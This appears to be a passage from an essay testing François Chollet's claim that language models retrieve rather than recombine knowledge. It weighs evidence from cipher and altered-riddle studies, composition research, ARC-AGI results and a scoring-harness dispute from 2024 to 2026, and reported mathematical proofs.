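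Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on all 25 possible shifts, with seven-letter strings that are common in online text. With a plain prompt to think step by step, the results included:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4% |

The three Llama models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so scaling clearly helped here. Chollet could answer that a larger model has room to memorize more shifts, and there are only 25. But the largest Llama model's score rose to 61% when it worked from a general instruction generated from three example questions. Its parameters had not changed, so it must already have been able to do more than its earlier score showed.

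The reasoning model o3-mini made about 10 mistakes in 625 attempts. This fits Chollet's view that models need to work on a problem while they are solving it. It also supports the view of Patel's friends, because OpenAI added that ability to a language model within months of the interview.

The early reasoning models were less reliable. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier LLMs on many tests but was still affected in the same ways by its training to predict the next word. In February 2025 Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek's R1 to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" by shifting each letter three places. It failed all five times, usually by swapping two neighboring letters. Chen and colleagues did not use random nonsense words, so o3-mini's score doesn't show that this weakness had disappeared.

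### Altered riddles

Another of Chollet's examples has held up better. For some months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the familiar trick question compares one kilo of each. Chollet writes that developers fixed such mistakes one at a time, and that small changes to the wording would bring them back.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions with different answers. The leading models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often giving the stock solution when it no longer applied. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals.

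Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered with extended reasoning turned off:

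| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to get the altered version wrong. This is direct evidence that recent models that answer without reasoning first use the kind of retrieval Chollet describes.

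The models still got half of the altered riddles right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly took the large majority of them literally, so the mistakes are not evidence that language models can only fit curves. If the mistake were inherent to fitting curves, it would be hard to explain why one model mostly avoids it. The wording may also mislead, since "How is this possible?" suggests a trick.

### Composition

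In the keynote Chollet also cited the reversal curse, which had surprised him. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not infer that B is A. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who discovered this, also found that models could make the inference when "A is B" was in the prompt. So the curse concerns how models store facts during training, and is weak evidence about whether they can combine facts given in the prompt.

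His last example was work by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on composition, which means chaining simple steps into a longer calculation. They concluded that LLMs match parts of a problem to calculations seen in training, without learning the general procedure. But they found that accuracy fell as problems needed more steps, which contradicts Chollet's hypothesis that complexity makes no difference.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a similar result for the reasoning models of that time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255. Models began to fail at around eight disks, and giving them the algorithm did not help. They then only had to follow its steps, so this was a failure to carry out a long procedure accurately. Familiarity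 with a puzzle may still matter, because the models went longer without a mistake in some kinds of puzzle than in others.

Patel had suggested that the middle layers of a network might already be combining small programs. Chollet replied "Possibly. Why not?", but added that such a network should be able to solve ARC. Researchers have since found some composition by examining networks directly. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas, which the model used to reach "Austin". When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was both using a memorized association and combining two facts.

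There is also evidence about exact algorithms, which Chollet thinks curves represent poorly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a small network that had grokked modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, treated numbers as rotations around a circle. It had learned a general method rather than a table of answers, but rotation is smooth, so this algorithm is unusually easy for a curve to represent. Neither result shows a base LLM assembling a long new program, but together they make it hard to maintain that such a model has "zero ability" to recombine what it knows.

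### The argument in debates about AI risk

Some people concerned about AI risk took the interview as a reason to expect AGI later. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user toby wrote that if Chollet was right, people might have read too much into LLMs' impressive feats, and AGI could be much further off than they thought. One commenter objected to forecasts that assume current methods plus more computation will be enough, such as Tom Davidson's model for the funder Open Philanthropy. The commenter also doubted that AI would soon automate scientific research, and thought much of the case for AI safety work depended on the same assumption about scaling.

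Another participant replied that the case for working on AI risk was older than language models. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had worried about it long before, and Open Philanthropy had begun serious work on AI in 2016, three years before GPT-2. Even if LLMs stopped improving, a different kind of AI could still be dangerous.

toby also saw that the argument could point the other way. If the only thing missing is an idea, someone could have it tomorrow, and existing computers might already be powerful enough to use it. A later comment in the thread contrasts this with scaling, where the supply of computation and data limits how fast AGI can arrive, and concludes that Chollet's view makes the date more uncertain, with much faster progress possible as well as slower. This seems right, because his premises concern which method will fail and not how long it would take to find one that works.

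## What the ARC-AGI results from 2024 to 2026 show

ARC-AGI should show whether a system can build new rules from parts it already knows. A model that only retrieves stored rules should fail on puzzles with new ones.

The kaleidoscope hypothesis suggests a weakness in this design. If there are few atoms, there are few short combinations of them. J. S. Wind's 142 operations make 2.9 million three-step chains, and a developer could generate a practice puzzle for each one. A model trained on all of them would rarely be tested on a new three-step rule, so a score means little unless we know how the system got it.

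### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

Scaling up pretraining did little to raise scores on the first version of the test. Chollet estimates that base LLMs grew about 50,000-fold while their scores rose from 0% to about 10%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score by any method was still only about 34% in early 2024.

ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the benchmark, announced that the record rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, which again trained its model further on the examples in each test task, had the top score. A second leaderboard allowed the largest commercial models and about 1,000 times the computing budget, but its scores were similar.

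In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better, scoring 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. Chollet guessed that o3 was in effect searching among possible chains of reasoning, much as program synthesis searches among programs. OpenAI had also trained it on 75% of the public practice puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but Chollet had no version of o3 trained without them for comparison.

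### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 kept the colored grids but made the rules harder to put together. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts, while GPT-4.5, a base LLM, scored 0%. ARC Prize (2025) presented the benchmark as a set of gaps that scaling alone would not close.

Sources disagree about o3's score. The Decoder, summarizing a talk by Chollet, puts it at 1 to 2%. Another figure, 6%, comes from a high-effort run in which the model answered only 15 of the 120 tasks. ARC Prize said people should not report the results of such partial runs, which were at best an upper bound. Either way, o3 scored in the low single digits. It could adapt, but seems to have done so only shallowly, since it mostly failed when a puzzle combined more rules.

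By the end of 2025, the best systems could solve about half the tasks. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports scores of 45% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 54% for a system by the startup Poetiq. Poetiq's method resembles the mixture of neural networks and program search that Chollet and Knoop had recommended a year earlier. According to The Decoder, a language model writes code for each puzzle, and the system runs the code, checks the result and repairs the errors. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had both passed 90%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

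Contest entries have to run offline on a small budget, so they cannot use these large commercial models. A team called NVARC won in 2025 with a score of 24.03%. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not explain how Chen's entry works.

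### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness dispute

ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version on March 25, 2026, replacing the puzzles with 135 small games. A system gets a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, but no information about the rules, the goal or which cells belong to the same object. It has to experiment, work out what matters and then plan.

The score depends on how many actions the system uses. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A score of 100% requires finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline, so most people would score well below that.

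The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and on July 24 ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2%.

Five days later OpenAI objected to the harness, the software around the model during the test. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

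Bigio and Sanders kept the model's reasoning and used a setting called compaction, which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. They estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

Chollet partly agreed. At the launch he had argued that a general intelligence should not need a special harness. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

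ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The gap is large on the hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
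| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and that the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score.

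The adapter scores are better evidence for judging Chollet's argument, because the standard harness is a worse test of recombination. Under the standard harness, a model can work out how a game works and then lose the idea by taking poor notes, while people who play the games keep their train of thought from one move to the next. The standard harness is still better for comparing companies, because it gives every model the same conditions.

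### Adaptation or scaling?

Chollet thinks scores rose only when systems began adapting to each task, and he concludes that recombination had been the missing part. Results from small models support his view. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025 with a paper on a 7-million-parameter model that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, from scratch in an hour and a half on data that included the worked examples from the test puzzles. Base LLMs thousands of times larger had scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2. But these small models can only solve ARC puzzles, so their scores are not evidence that adaptation is enough for general intelligence.

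Many of the best systems also build explicit models of the task, as Chollet expected. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had language models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against the game so far, and use it to plan their moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, though games that went badly got a second attempt at a higher reasoning setting. It had previously scored 13% with the same parameters.

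GPT-6 Astra did something similar without instructions from a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game. One plan in its notes reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colors of two moving mechanisms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for symbolic models, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But Marcus (2026) adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

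Nobody had to design the notation in these notes, which supports Patel's friends, who expected reasoning to be easy to add to a large pretrained model. OpenAI has said little about how Astra works, so it might depend on some unpublished idea. But Google and Anthropic also had models above 97% within ten weeks, which suggests that the companies used similar methods and that none of them needed a rare insight.

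It is hard to say how much each ingredient contributed. ChatSlide's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived With GPT-6 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI's Aidan Clark, Astra was by far the company's largest training run, so pretraining grew as well. Astra also scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". This result blurs the line that Chollet draws between base LLMs and systems that adapt, although Astra at that setting still isn't a base LLM answering in one go, since it plays for many moves and can use what it wrote earlier.

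Patel's friends were right about how hard it would be to add reasoning. o3 arrived six months after the interview, and the later systems that nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 were still language models.

Astra may still lack the library of reusable pieces that Chollet's account requires. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) argues that Astra discards its notation after use, so nothing accumulates from one task to the next. It can, however, build up tools within a single game. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added separate programs for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. A person who had played fifty such games would probably reuse some of these tools in the next one.

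### Practice and cost

Training on similar tasks explains part of the gains. OpenAI trained o3 on public puzzles, and NVARC trained its model on large numbers of generated ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's contest, also warns of a subtler kind of overfitting. A leading model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual mapping from numbers to colors, although the prompt had not mentioned colors. The model's training data must have included ARC data, whether or not its developer intended to prepare it for the test.

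Practice is less likely to explain most of the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Companies could train on games like the 25 public ones, but the hidden games have different rules, and Astra solved nearly all of them. It would have needed a stored rule for almost every game to do this by retrieval. More plausibly, practice taught it a general way of exploring, which a person would call learning to play such games.

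Astra also learned more efficiently than people by one measure, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish humans from AI. But unlike Chollet's 2019 formula, action efficiency doesn't account for what the system learned before the game. Nobody has applied the formula to Astra, but its earlier training would presumably lower its score a great deal.

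People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817. Its games came from the 110 that are not public, so it cost at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Costs on ARC-AGI-2 have fallen quickly. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $77.16 per task and Poetiq $30.57. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit for Kaggle entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Chen's entry solved far more tasks than Poetiq's had a year earlier and, if that limit applied to it, cost about a seventieth as much per task. Case and Danger's much weaker search program cost $0.000035 per task.

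These figures leave out the cost of training, which matters if an entry starts from a large pretrained model. Still, they make it hard to argue that high scores on ARC-AGI-2 come only from using huge amounts of computation on each puzzle. There is not yet similar evidence for ARC-AGI-3.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics also tests AI systems, without using ARC's colored grids. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Later in the year OpenAI produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

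No model could have memorized the solution to an open problem, so these results are stronger evidence against pure retrieval than any ARC score. A model could have memorized techniques and combined them in a way nobody had tried, but that would be recombination rather than retrieval. The results also make the early ARC-AGI-3 results look less informative, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous conjecture while scoring 7.8% on games that members of the public could play.

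In his March 2026 interview with Y Combinator, Chollet limited what follows from this by distinguishing domains where answers can be checked from those where they can't. In mathematics, software can check a formal proof line by line, so a company can reward a model for millions of correct attempts, and a model can keep trying until a proof passes. There is no comparable check on whether a business strategy is wise or an essay is insightful.

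Like mathematics, ARC-AGI lets a solver check its work reliably. A solver can test a proposed puzzle rule against the examples, and a player can see when a game level is over. So a system can succeed at both and still be much weaker at tasks whose answers are harder to check. This doesn't mean that the systems don't recombine ideas in mathematics, since a model still has to come up with a combination before a check can show that it works.

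How it does so matters, because Chollet does not regard exhaustive search as very intelligent. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team described AI as working exhaustively through open problems once people had formalized them. But there are far too many possible proofs to try them all, so a model needs good intuitions about where to look. Chollet gives neural networks this role in program synthesis.

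### Chollet's predictions and his views now

In June 2024 Chollet doubted that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year, but o3 did so in six months. His reservation about models trained for the test partly applies to o3, but he did not use it to dismiss the model. He wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

Chollet's claim that scaling pretraining would not be enough held up much better. Base LLMs stayed near 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and at 0% on ARC-AGI-2 while other methods improved. He was wrong that the reasoning part would be very hard to find. He also forecast that there would be more software engineers in five years, a period that ends in 2029.

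The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games and the mathematical proofs come close to the critical mass of new cases Chollet had asked for, and he seems to have changed his view. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's results he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

Chollet does not appear to think AGI has arrived. He reviewed ARC Prize's analysis of Astra before publication, and it calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI. The reasons given are that the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world. Knoop told TNW that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*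 (2026).

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Models will probably do badly at first, but low scores alone would mean little, because ARC Prize designs each version around what current systems cannot do. The time models take to catch up is more informative. On the first version, this took about five years, until o3. Leading models passed 90% on the second within 16 months, and on the third, with the provider adapter, in just over five months.
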